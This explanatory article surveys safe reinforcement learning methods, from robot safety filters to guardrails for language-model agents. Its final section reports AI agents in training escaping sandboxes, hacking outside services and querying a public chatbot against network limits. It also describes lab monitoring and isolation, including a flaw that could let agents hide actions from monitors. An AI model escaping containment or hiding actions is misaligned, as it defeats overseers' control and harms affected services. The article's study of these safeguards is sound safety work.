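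The switching thresholds affect the trade-off between the two kinds of error. In the setting above, the safety policy took over when the estimated return time exceeded 70 steps and gave back control when it fell below 30. The agent reached about 70 per cent of its goals, compared with 98 per cent for an unprotected agent, partly because the safety policy kept the cart away from goals near the edge of its track. With both thresholds at 30, the agent made no mistakes in any run but reached very few goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals but made far more mistakes. For the drone, equal thresholds were safest, so a designer can't simply copy settings from one machine to another.

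### Cautious policy updates

An agent's policy can also be unreliable where it has little experience. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, change how the policy learns instead of ruling out actions. Ordinary methods calculate which small change to the policy would improve the objective most. SHAPO adds a step:

1. The algorithm calculates the direction in which the policy would improve.
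2. It moves a copy of the policy a short way in the opposite direction, to a similar policy that performs worse.
3. It calculates the direction of improvement again, from this worse policy.
4. It applies that second direction to the original policy.

The worse copy of the policy stands for the possibility that the current policy is not as good as it looks. Mani and colleagues show that this copy represents the most likely of the pessimistic cases if uncertainty about the policy's parameters follows a particular normal distribution.

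They illustrate the effect with a policy that chooses a number from a normal distribution. The policy rarely chooses an action three standard deviations from its average. At the adjustment strength used in their example, a bad result from such an action changes the policy about 30 per cent more than usual, while a good result changes it about 24 per cent less, so the policy reacts more strongly to rare accidents than to rare successes. For an action one standard deviation from the average, both changes are within 1 per cent of the usual size. At the weaker setting that most often worked best in their experiments, the same formula gives a difference of only about 4 per cent for the rare action.

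Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to existing safe learning methods, including CPO and the Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues. Two simulated walkers, Ant and Walker2d, had to run fast, and every fall counted as a failure. Over 5 million training steps and five runs per method, SHAPO reduced the total number of falls. These totals, which the paper gives only as graphs, include the early falls, since training begins with a random policy. On Walker2d, the 95th percentile of falls per episode stayed close to one, so at least about 5% of episodes still ended in a fall.

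In two Safety Gym tasks, applying the adjustment to the policy alone reduced the safety cost during training. Applying a similar adjustment to the critic alone did not, and could even increase it. The adjustment makes the critic less sensitive to small changes but not necessarily more cautious, because the critic's training objective treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

How cautious the agent should be at each stage of training remains unclear. The main version of SHAPO keeps the size of the adjustment fixed, but uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, so the same adjustment corresponds to an increasingly extreme case. If every recorded move counted as independent evidence, the most common setting would represent the worst 8 per cent of cases after 10,000 moves and the worst four in a million after 100,000. The agent would become more pessimistic as it learned more. Mani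 and colleagues defend this by arguing that too much caution early on would suppress exploration, and note that successive moves are far from independent. A version that shrinks the adjustment over time also did better than the unmodified method.

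## Can an agent learn what is dangerous without failing first?

The agents described so far learned their safety estimates mostly from failures, either their own or ones collected for them. The craft, for example, needed five crashes to learn its safety measure and five to learn its action mask.

### The first five crashes

Suppose the masked craft starts every flight at height 3 and its risk table initially contains only zeros, so it treats every action as safe. The accompanying table shows one of the shortest sequences of crashes from which it learns all the fatal actions.

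| Flight | Action at height 3 | Action at height 4 | What the craft can now rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fall | fall | falling at height 4 |
| 2 | low thrust | low thrust | low thrust at height 4 |
| 3 | fall | high thrust | high thrust at height 4 |
| 4 | fall | any | falling at height 3 |
| 5 | low thrust | any | low thrust at height 3 |

The craft has to repeat both fatal actions at height 3 because it first tried them while height 4 still looked harmless.

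Reapplying the update to stored moves avoids the last two crashes only if the first three flights included both of these actions. A craft that chooses between them at random has a one-in-four chance of using the same one in all three flights, and then it needs a fourth crash.

A failure penalty doesn't reduce the number of crashes. With a penalty of 3, γ = 0.8 and a step size of 1, the best Q-value at height 4 drops to −2 after three crashes. The craft then has to fall from height 3 again before the value of that action drops to 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, and it has to repeat low thrust as well. Each of these updates requires another crash. The action mask improves on the penalty only by preventing the sixth crash and any later ones.

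A more cautious start doesn't help either. If the craft assumed that every untried action was fatal, it would rule out high thrust at height 3, the only safe action, along with the two fatal ones. Before its first move, it has no evidence that high thrust is safer, and an action it picks at random is fatal two times in three. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) call safety without any prior knowledge an "ill-defined problem" in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. The craft needs information from outside its own trials to avoid the first crashes.

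### What the craft could know beforehand

The next table shows how different kinds of knowledge would change the count.

| What the craft knows at the start | Crashes it still needs |
|---|---|
| nothing | 5, or 3 at best with stored moves |
| all actions at height 4 have the same effect | 3, or 2 with stored moves |
| high thrust is safe at height 3 | 0, if it tries nothing else there |
| another craft's records of all five fatal moves | 0, but the other craft crashed at least 3 times |
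| a correct simulator | 0, apart from crashes in the simulator |
| a correct model learned from safe flights higher up | 0 |

The second row relies on an assumption about similarity, like the smoothness that Heim and colleagues built into their Gaussian process. It lets the craft learn from one crash what would otherwise take several. The assumption helps only where the machine does behave similarly. If the craft made the same assumption about height 3, one fatal fall would also lead it to rule out high thrust, the only action that can save it.

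Recorded failures and simulators mainly change where the failures happen. Recovery RL's surgical robot learned from 649 recorded violations before the count of its own failures began, and SQRL's agents practised in a setting where failures were acceptable. This can be very worthwhile if a simulated fall does no harm. It is less so if someone has to produce the recorded failures on a real machine, or if the simulator is wrong about the dangerous states.

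The remaining kinds of knowledge that could reduce the total number of failures, including the early ones, are a policy that already behaves safely and a model learned from ordinary movement.

### Which actions a good policy makes irrelevant

In their 2021 study of exploration requirements, Massiani and colleagues worked out how much an agent must learn to protect a given policy. Their agent takes the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposes. So it only has to rule out the critical set, which is the set of fatal actions at least as close to the proposed action as the closest safe action is.

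In the continuous craft with a maximum thrust of 0.5, the viable thrusts at position 0.4 run from 0.28 to 0.5. If the policy proposes 0.2, the closest viable thrust is 0.08 away. The critical thrusts are the fatal ones closer to the proposal than that, which run from 0.12 up to 0.28 and make up 57 per cent of the fatal range. The agent could wrongly believe that a thrust of 0.05 was safe and never fail as a result, because 0.28 is closer to the proposal. It could also wrongly forbid everything above 0.28 without losing anything. If the policy proposes 0.3, no thrust at this position is critical, because 0.3 is already viable.

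To see why this is enough, suppose the permitted set contains the viable action closest to the proposal. The agent's choice is then at least as close as that action, so it is either viable or critical. If the set excludes all critical actions, the choice must be viable, and no viable action is closer. Otherwise, the agent may choose a critical action.

Designers usually make a safe set smaller than necessary as a precaution. Massiani and colleagues show that this precaution is unnecessary in many places when the set only has to protect one policy.

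However, an agent that finds its errors by following the policy usually finds them by failing, so the policy prevents failures only where it was already right. For example, if the craft's policy falls at height 3, both fatal actions there are critical, and the craft still needs all five crashes, or three at best.

The experiment is consistent with this. The agent followed a linear policy, setting thrust to 0.7 minus 0.3 times the position, which was safe in only part of the range. It crashed four times in 20 flights, the last time in the fifteenth. The resulting actions differed from the closest safe ones by at most 10 per cent of the thrust range.

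An agent's policy keeps changing as it learns a task, and the critical set changes with it. If the craft's policy at height 3 switches from hovering to falling, two actions that the agent could previously ignore safely become critical. Massiani and colleagues leave open how much more an agent must sample when this happens.

### Training only on safe behaviour

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that even safety critics need examples of unsafe moves to estimate risk. Their method avoids this problem by having a separate behaviour policy, rather than the learned policy, choose every training action. The behaviour policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must stay within the safe set and be random enough to try a variety of actions. Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose, so the agent can end up with a better policy than the one that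 collected its data.

The designer can write the behaviour policy by hand, train a network to imitate an existing controller, or fit a network to recorded data that contains no failures. When fitting a network this way, Lim and colleagues train only on the recordings, because a fitted policy may give some probability to actions that lead outside the safe set.

Training only on safe actions can lead ordinary Q-learning to prefer fatal ones. Suppose the craft's behaviour policy chooses evenly among the viable actions, and each step of hovering at height 3 carries a fuel penalty of 0.1. Hovering is the only viable action at that height, so the craft never tries falling or low thrust there, and their Q-values stay at the starting value of 0. Hovering gets a value of −0.1, because the update uses the highest Q-value at the next step, which is the 0 of the untested actions. Both fatal actions now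 have higher Q-values than hovering, so the craft will choose one of them the first time it acts on its Q-values at height 3, even though it never crashed in training.

To prevent this, Lim and colleagues replace the maximum in the Q-learning update. The new target is

r + γ · λ · ln Σ π_b(a′ | s′) · exp( Q(s′, a′) / λ )

The sum is over the actions a′ in the next state, and π_b(a′ | s′) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes each one. A small amount of uniform randomness keeps these probabilities above zero. The expression is a softened maximum in which actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes have little weight. It approaches the average Q-value under the behaviour policy as λ grows, and the ordinary maximum as λ shrinks.

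After training, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to π_b(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a) / λ ). It favours actions with high Q-values but is penalised for departing from the behaviour policy, π_b.

For the craft at height 3, suppose the added randomness gives each fatal action a probability of 0.01 in π_b. With γ = 0.8, the trained craft makes a fatal move about 3 per cent of the time when λ = 1 and 36 per cent of the time when λ = 0.1. High thrust is still the most likely action in both cases, so a craft that always took the most likely action would hover. The new target makes the untested actions much less attractive than ordinary Q-learning does, but the agent still doesn't learn that they are fatal.

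Lim and colleagues prove that the equation behind this update has exactly one solution, using the same contraction argument as for ordinary Q-learning. That solution includes a value for every state-action pair, but safe training never updates the values of the fatal pairs. In their grid test, those values stayed at 0.

The grid experiment used FrozenLake, a standard exercise in which an agent must cross a grid of 16 squares without falling into holes. The handwritten policy that collected the data never moved the agent towards a hole and favoured the best paths, so knowledge of the danger was already built into it. Both the new method and ordinary Q-learning learned better policies than this one from its data, and the new method learned faster and more consistently.

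The other test was CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. Lim and colleagues counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. The behaviour policies came from a standard feedback controller. The method learned to balance the pole in most settings, including some where established methods for learning from recorded data failed. It did poorly when the forces were continuous and the behaviour policy had to be estimated from recordings. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the imperfect estimate, and note that the method cannot go far beyond what the behaviour policy covers.

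Some of the learned policies still tilted the pole past 9 degrees, though less often than most rival policies with similar returns. Lim and colleagues concede that in practice their formulation allows a small probability of unsafe states, and they don't report how often the behaviour policy exceeded the limit during training. The tests therefore don't show that the agent avoids failures in training, which the method assumes.

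### Departing from a cautious policy a little at a time

An agent that always follows a safe behaviour policy can't test anything that policy avoids. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that lets the agent try new actions as long as a cautious "prior policy" could still take over without exceeding the cost limit. The prior policy can come from a simulator or recorded data, and it may be poor at the task.

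Before each action, the agent adds up

cost so far + γᵗ · (highest plausible cost of taking the action and then following the prior)

If the total is below the limit d, the agent carries out the action; otherwise, the prior takes over. Suppose the limit is 5, γ is 0.9, and the agent has used up 3 after two steps. If the action and what follows could use up 2 more, the total is 3 + 0.81 × 2 = 4.62, so the agent goes ahead. If they could use up 3 more, the total is 5.43, so the prior takes over.

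The agent estimates the highest plausible cost with a learned model of how the system moves. The model also estimates its own uncertainty, and the algorithm adds a penalty for this uncertainty to the predicted cost of every step, so unfamiliar actions have high estimated costs at first. As the agent collects data, the penalty shrinks and the prior has to intervene less often.

The agent plans new behaviour in imagined runs inside the model. An imagined run ends when the prior would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. For a craft whose prior always fires high thrust, this estimate is 0, so any plan that earns more than that without triggering the prior is an improvement. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain encourages the agent to collect data that will later let it act more freely.

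Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, with high probability. They also bound the regret, which is the total reward the agent loses over N episodes compared with the best permitted policy. The bound is of the order

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ describes how much information the collected data can contain about the dynamics. If Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Some earlier guarantees covered only the final policy, and allowed the agent to perform arbitrarily badly while it explored.

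Both theorems require smooth dynamics with known bounds and a model whose stated uncertainty is correct. The prior must also be at least as safe as the best permitted policy from every state, including states it would never reach on its own. For the craft, always firing high thrust meets this condition, but always firing low thrust does not, because it is fatal at height 3. The baselines of Chow and colleagues do not meet it either.

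The limit d also has to be positive. Costs are never negative, so with d = 0 the total could never be below the limit, and the prior would control every step. If each crash has a cost of 1, the agent can improve on its prior only if the designer accepts an expected number of crashes above zero.

In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained a prior under altered dynamics and then let the agent learn under the true ones. They compared SOOPER with Wagener and colleagues' method and two standard algorithms for constrained problems, all starting from the same prior. Only SOOPER kept its measured average cost within the limit throughout learning in every task. It earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit when learning to swing up a pendulum from small greyscale images.

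In another test, the prior came from two million recorded moves in a Safety Gym navigation task. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and outperformed the competing methods. The reported costs cover only online learning, so they exclude any violations in the recorded moves.

The physical test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit after every round of training. This is better evidence than most results in this field because the car learned on real hardware and the results include the early rounds. However, the car could still have touched a tyre while its cost stayed within the limit.

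### Learning how the machine moves

Unlike a safety critic, a model of movement can learn from moves in which nothing went wrong. For example, without thrust, the continuous craft sinks at a speed of about 0.249 at s = 0.2 and 0.321 at s = 0.3. A straight line through these two points reaches 0.5, the most that full thrust can counteract, at s ≈ 0.55. This is close to the true border of the viability kernel at 0.56. The craft could also use the safety measure to locate this border from a distance.

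The craft has never checked the line beyond s = 0.3, so the prediction would be badly wrong if gravity rose suddenly at 0.4. Eisele and colleagues therefore train their agent to avoid both failures and states where its model is uncertain. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, takes the first part of its name from Dyna, an older design in which an agent learns partly from experience that a model generates. The designer defines the failure set and supplies some initial data from the machine.

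Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent fits a model to all the data so far. The model consists of seven neural networks, each of which predicts the next state. The agent trusts it only for state-action pairs where the networks nearly agree.
2. It trains a safety filter entirely in imagined runs. A run counts as a failure if it enters the failure set or leaves the trusted region.
3. It trains a task policy with the filter in place, both in imagined runs and in 40,000 moves on the real system.
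4. It adds the real moves to its data, which enlarges the trusted region for the next round.

The filter can learn from as many crashes in the model as necessary, so it doesn't need any on the real system. In the first rounds, it keeps the agent close to the initial data. Later, it can permit actions it had forbidden only because the model's predictions for them were uncertain.

This growth depends on similarity between states. If the craft used a table with an independent entry for each state-action pair, an untried fall from height 2 would stay uncertain forever, because the filter would never allow it. With a neural network, the craft can become confident about an action just outside the trusted region after trying many actions just inside it.

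### How the filter learns

For each state, the filter draws a flat boundary through the range of possible actions. It permits every action on one side and projects any other proposed action onto the boundary.

In CartPole, the action is a single force between −1 and 1, and the filter outputs a number in the same range. Its sign gives the direction in which forces are safe, and its size gives the share of forces that the filter forbids. An output of 0.75 permits only forces from 0.5 to 1, while 0.25 permits forces from −0.5 to 1. An earlier method, DH-RL, learned the slope and offset of the boundary separately, so infinitely many outputs described the same boundary. When Eisele and colleagues used this representation in their own method, the method couldn't learn a reliable filter.

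The filter earns 1 for each imagined step inside the safe and trusted region, and −1/(1 − γ) for leaving it, which ends the run. If it stays inside for T steps, its total discounted reward is

(1 − 2γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, this is −100 if the next move leaves the region, zero if the filter leaves it after about 69 steps, and 100 if the filter never leaves it. A second term penalises large outputs so that the filter forbids no more than necessary. Without this term, the CartPole agent stayed just as safe but performed worse.

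The filter has to work for whatever the task policy proposes, including bad proposals. Half of the imagined runs therefore use the latest policy with some noise, and the other half use noise alone. Many runs start from states shortly before an earlier imagined failure (10 to 50 steps in CartPole), when the filter may still be able to prevent it. Others start from states in runs that earned a high task reward, because an overcautious filter would do the most damage there. Without this choice of starting states, the real CartPole system failed more often.

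As in the work on filters described earlier, the task policy pays a penalty when the filter corrects it.

### Two orders of magnitude fewer failures

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated machines, with ten training runs on each. In their version of CartPole, the cart had to reach a goal at position 4.1 on a track that ended at 4.8, without letting the pole tilt more than about 24 degrees. The initial data came from near the centre, so the agent had to extend its trusted region a long way to reach the goal.

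The second machine was Walker, a two-legged robot with six motors and a state described by 17 numbers. Its torso had to stay within limits on height and tilt. The upper height limit created unviable states, because once the robot had jumped too hard, nothing it did in the air could keep it below the limit.

On CartPole, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of its ten runs. On both CartPole and Walker, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than PPO-Lagrangian, DH-RL, or Infoprop-Dyna. Infoprop-Dyna, which also learns from a model but has no protection, earned the most reward on both. Dyna-SAuR earned more than the other two safe methods on CartPole and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker.

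Safety on the real system depends on the model being accurate where the agent trusts it. Eisele and colleagues checked this for the first five models of one CartPole run by comparing predictions with the true next state on two grids of 81 by 81 states, with 32 actions in each. Inside the trusted region, every prediction was off by less than 0.01. The model was also accurate in a much larger area that the agent did not yet trust, so the trusted region was smaller than it needed to be. This supports the explanation for the low failure count on CartPole, but it doesn't guarantee safety, and the check did not cover Walker.

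The trusted region grew less for Walker, whose reward was good from the start but hardly improved. Eisele and colleagues list exploration in high-dimensional systems as a limitation. The method is also slow, because it retrains both the filter and the task policy from scratch in every round. On a powerful graphics processor, a full run took about 8 hours for CartPole and 24 for Walker.

### What came before the count

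The failure counts start after the initial data was collected. That data consisted of 30,000 moves for CartPole, which is less than one round of training, and 4 million for Walker, which is as much as a hundred rounds. Walker needed so much because the filter permits and forbids whole regions of a six-dimensional action space, and the model has to be accurate throughout the permitted part.

Eisele and colleagues collected these data using a stabilising controller with no safety constraints, adding noise to its actions and replacing every second one with a random action. For Walker, the controller was a partly trained reinforcement learning agent, and the falls during its training are also missing from the failure count. Eisele and colleagues don't report how many failures the initial data contain. If only one Walker move in a thousand had ended in a failure, there would have been 4,000 failures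 before the count began.

The comparison is still fair because Infoprop-Dyna received the same data, and PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL practised for the same number of steps before their failures were counted. The hundredfold reduction is therefore good evidence that Dyna-SAuR makes better use of the same amount of initial experience. It does not show that a Walker could learn from scratch with so few falls.

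In principle, the initial data doesn't have to contain any failures, because the designer defines the failure set and the model only has to learn how the machine moves. Eisele and colleagues say that logged data from any other policy could replace theirs, which would include logs from a controller that never fell. They did not test this, and such a controller might not try enough different actions. Their model got its broad coverage from random actions, which are the most likely to make a real robot fall.

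## Do these methods apply to language-model agents in training?

When a language model only writes text, most of its mistakes in training are harmless because nobody acts on what it writes. An agent, however, writes commands that other software carries out, such as running code or placing an order. These commands take effect even during training, so the agent's mistakes can do harm, much like those of a robot practising on a real floor.

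### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The next widely reported incident happened during training. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was practising finding information without internet access got past the network restrictions and asked a public chatbot for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, which quotes the company's report. An automatic stop failed to trigger, and staff ended the run two and a half hours after they received an alert.

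OpenAI had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

If the failure set includes every state in which the agent has reached the live internet, this was a failure during training. A designer who wanted to prevent such a failure with a learned safety estimate would first have to define states, actions and failures for an agent that works with text.

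### What counts as a state or a failure?

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) provides such definitions and tests them on tasks that include a simulated online shop. There, the agent starts with a full cart and must bring the total below 50 dollars by removing at most five items.

| Term | Craft | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | height | cart contents, budget and removals left |
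| Action | fall, low thrust or high thrust | text, such as a command to remove an item |
| Failure set | the ground | a cart over budget at checkout |
| Unviable state | height 4 | a cart that the remaining removals cannot bring within budget |

Suppose the cart costs 95 dollars, the agent has two removals left, and the most expensive items cost 30 and 20 dollars. Removing both would bring the total down to 45 dollars. If the agent removes a 5-dollar item first, the last removal can only bring it down to 60. The agent has not yet overspent, but it can no longer avoid doing so.

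The definitions work well for the shop because it has a small set of moves and an exact budget. They are harder to apply to an agent with access to a whole computer. Such an agent sees only a text description of its surroundings, and the same description can fit both a safe and a dangerous situation. If the craft could not tell heights 1, 2 and 3 apart, and could not work out its height from its earlier moves, it would have to fire high thrust every time and would earn nothing. Pandya and colleagues therefore define the agent's state by its recent history of observations and actions.

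There are also too many possible actions for the agent to check each one against a threshold. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible commands of ten tokens. Banning single tokens doesn't help much, because the same token can appear in both harmless and destructive commands.

Failures are harder to define, too. Deleting a thousand files may be a disaster or exactly what the user asked for. Some failures are also discovered long after the agent acts. Since July, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity, and The Straits Times reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

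Missing labels can make a safety estimate useless. Suppose the masked craft has γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.1, but only one in ten of its crashes are labeled as failures and the rest are treated as normal endings. With a small step size, its estimated risk for each action at height 4 settles near 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, instead of the 0.8 it would reach with complete labels. The estimates for the two fatal actions at height 3 settle at about 0.064. All five estimates are below the threshold, so the mask never removes these actions for long, however often the craft crashes.

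### A guardrail that chooses a way out

Many guardrails for language models only detect unsafe output and block it. Pandya and colleagues point out that refusing to act can be dangerous, for example when a car is heading for an obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, also supplies a replacement action.

ReGuard is a small language model with about one billion parameters. The researchers trained it in simulation with double deep Q-learning, a neural-network version of Q-learning designed to reduce overestimated values. It learns the worst future margin, using the discounted reachability equation from Fisac and colleagues' earlier work. In the shop, the margin is the budget minus the cart total. If the predicted worst margin after a proposed action is positive, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise ReGuard writes a different action, choosing each token with probability proportional to

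exp( ( Q_b + β · Q_safe ) / T )

Q_b is the score the original language model gives the token, Q_safe is the token's safety value, β is the weight on safety, and T controls how random the choice is. Suppose the original model scores "straight" 2 points higher than "left", so with T = 1 it picks "straight" 88 per cent of the time. If "left" has a safety value 1.5 points higher and β is 2, ReGuard picks "left" 73 per cent of the time. Unlike an action mask, this formula leaves the more dangerous token some probability.

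The main test used a simulated car that had to pass obstacles without leaving the road. At each step, the guardrail read a text description of the scene and chose left, right or straight ahead. The researchers compared ReGuard with general language models not trained for the task, and with a version of the safety method that received the car's exact position instead of text.

| Guardrail steering the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
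|---|---|---|
| Exact position instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the version with exact positions, so the text description was not a serious obstacle here. GPT-5 rejected 94 per cent of the actions that would still have let the car stay safe, compared with only 1 per cent for ReGuard. But ReGuard overestimated its ability to rescue the car later, recognising only 56 per cent of the actions from which its own recovery attempt would fail.

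The researchers also used ReGuard as a filter for three other language models, intervening only when it predicted danger. This raised the success rate of all three without retraining. A rival monitor predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. Adding a recovery policy to that monitor hardly helped because, like a ban that covers only the craft's actions at height 4, the monitor often raised the alarm when a crash was already unavoidable.

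In the shop, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget. The same small model kept five within budget before this training, and GPT-4o kept seven with no special training. With only eight carts, this is weak evidence that the method helps. The driving results are stronger, but the driving agent had only three physical moves.

All these figures come from tests of the finished guardrail, so they exclude the simulated failures it learned from. The agents it protected were also not learning during the tests. Pandya and colleagues present ReGuard as a safeguard for deployment, and using it while an agent trains would raise problems already seen in robotics. The agent may come to depend on the guardrail, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone did on its safety filter. Language models also commonly train with PPO or similar algorithms, which need a correction when something other than the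 policy chooses the action.

### Warnings before the offending words

A guardrail can also monitor a model's internal activity instead of its text. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) treats a partly written reply as a dynamical system. The system's state is the vector that represents the latest token at the model's twentieth layer. The failure set contains replies that a separate classifier, trained on tweets, rates as more likely offensive than not.

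Karnik and Bansal's method, BRT-Align, predicts the worst margin the reply will reach if the model continues without interference. When this value is at or below a threshold, the method tries small random changes to the model's internal state and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome. The language model's weights stay the same. They trained one version of the predictor with a reachability equation and a simpler version on the label of the finished reply.

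On the model Llama 2, the reachability version flagged 98 per cent of replies that turned out offensive and passed 75 per cent of the others. The simpler version flagged 96 per cent and passed 84 per cent. Across five models, the reachability version raised its first alarm earlier, between the 7th and 12th token on average, compared with the 10th to 29th for the simpler version.

Passing 75 per cent of harmless replies may not be good enough when failures are rare. If one reply in a hundred were offensive, the reachability version would flag about 26 replies in every hundred, and 96 per cent of those would be harmless. A system that stopped for human review after every flag would spend most of its time waiting.

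The steering test used only prompts that normally produced an offensive reply. The reachability version made between 54 per cent (Falcon-7B) and 85 per cent (Qwen2-1.5B) of the replies inoffensive, compared with between 12 and 48 per cent for two earlier methods that also adjust the internal state. The same classifier supplied the training labels and scored the results, so steering could have produced replies that it wrongly scored as inoffensive. The steered replies also tended to fit the prompt less well, such as one that asked the reader to imagine being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

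BRT-Align learned from recorded replies and acts only when a finished model is in use, so its success rates don't measure failures during the language model's training. Karnik and Bansal tested only offensive language and leave other harms, such as misinformation, to future work. A command that damages a computer may contain no offensive words, so an agent would need a failure label based on what its commands do.

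### Penalising a reply after the model has written it

Some methods include safety in a language model's training. The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to write replies that people prefer. In 2023, Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which separates helpfulness from harm. People judge replies on each, and the researchers use these judgements to train a reward model and a cost model. The language model then learns to earn reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. A Lagrangian multiplier sets the weight of the cost.

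The cost model is a learned safety estimate, but it works like a failure penalty. It scores a reply only after the language model has written it, so it doesn't restrict what the language model tries during training. This is acceptable for a chatbot whose training replies nobody reads, but poorly suited to an agent whose commands run immediately.

OpenAI's proposals for agents still include penalties. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 the company recommended lowering the scores of models that try to exploit their training environment. The company also recommended measures that don't rely on the agent having learned the right lesson.

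### What laboratories rely on

The goal of these proposals is a safety case for each training run, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposals combine training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it closely enough to pause a run automatically before harm occurs.

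By November, safety during training relied mainly on containment and monitoring. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. After its Claude models took unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

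Isolation resembles the hard-coded rules that Amodei and colleagues discussed in 2016. It needs no examples of failure and works from the first step of training, which no learned estimate is guaranteed to do. But it protects only against routes that the designers have thought of and closed properly, and on 20 September the agent found one they had missed.

OpenAI's monitoring is closer to a safety critic. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the responsible teams receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

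These classifiers are learned and operate during training, but they trigger a review instead of steering the agent to a safer action. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in 30 minutes, and 900 in the two and a half hours that passed on 20 September. An action mask, by contrast, would have to judge each command before it ran. None of the safeguards described here uses a learned estimate of future failure to do this while a frontier model trains.

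To train such an estimate, a laboratory would need examples of failure. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its isolated systems, and those attempts could in principle supply these examples, much as scripted collisions did for Recovery RL. The estimate would also have to be based on everything the agent did. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.
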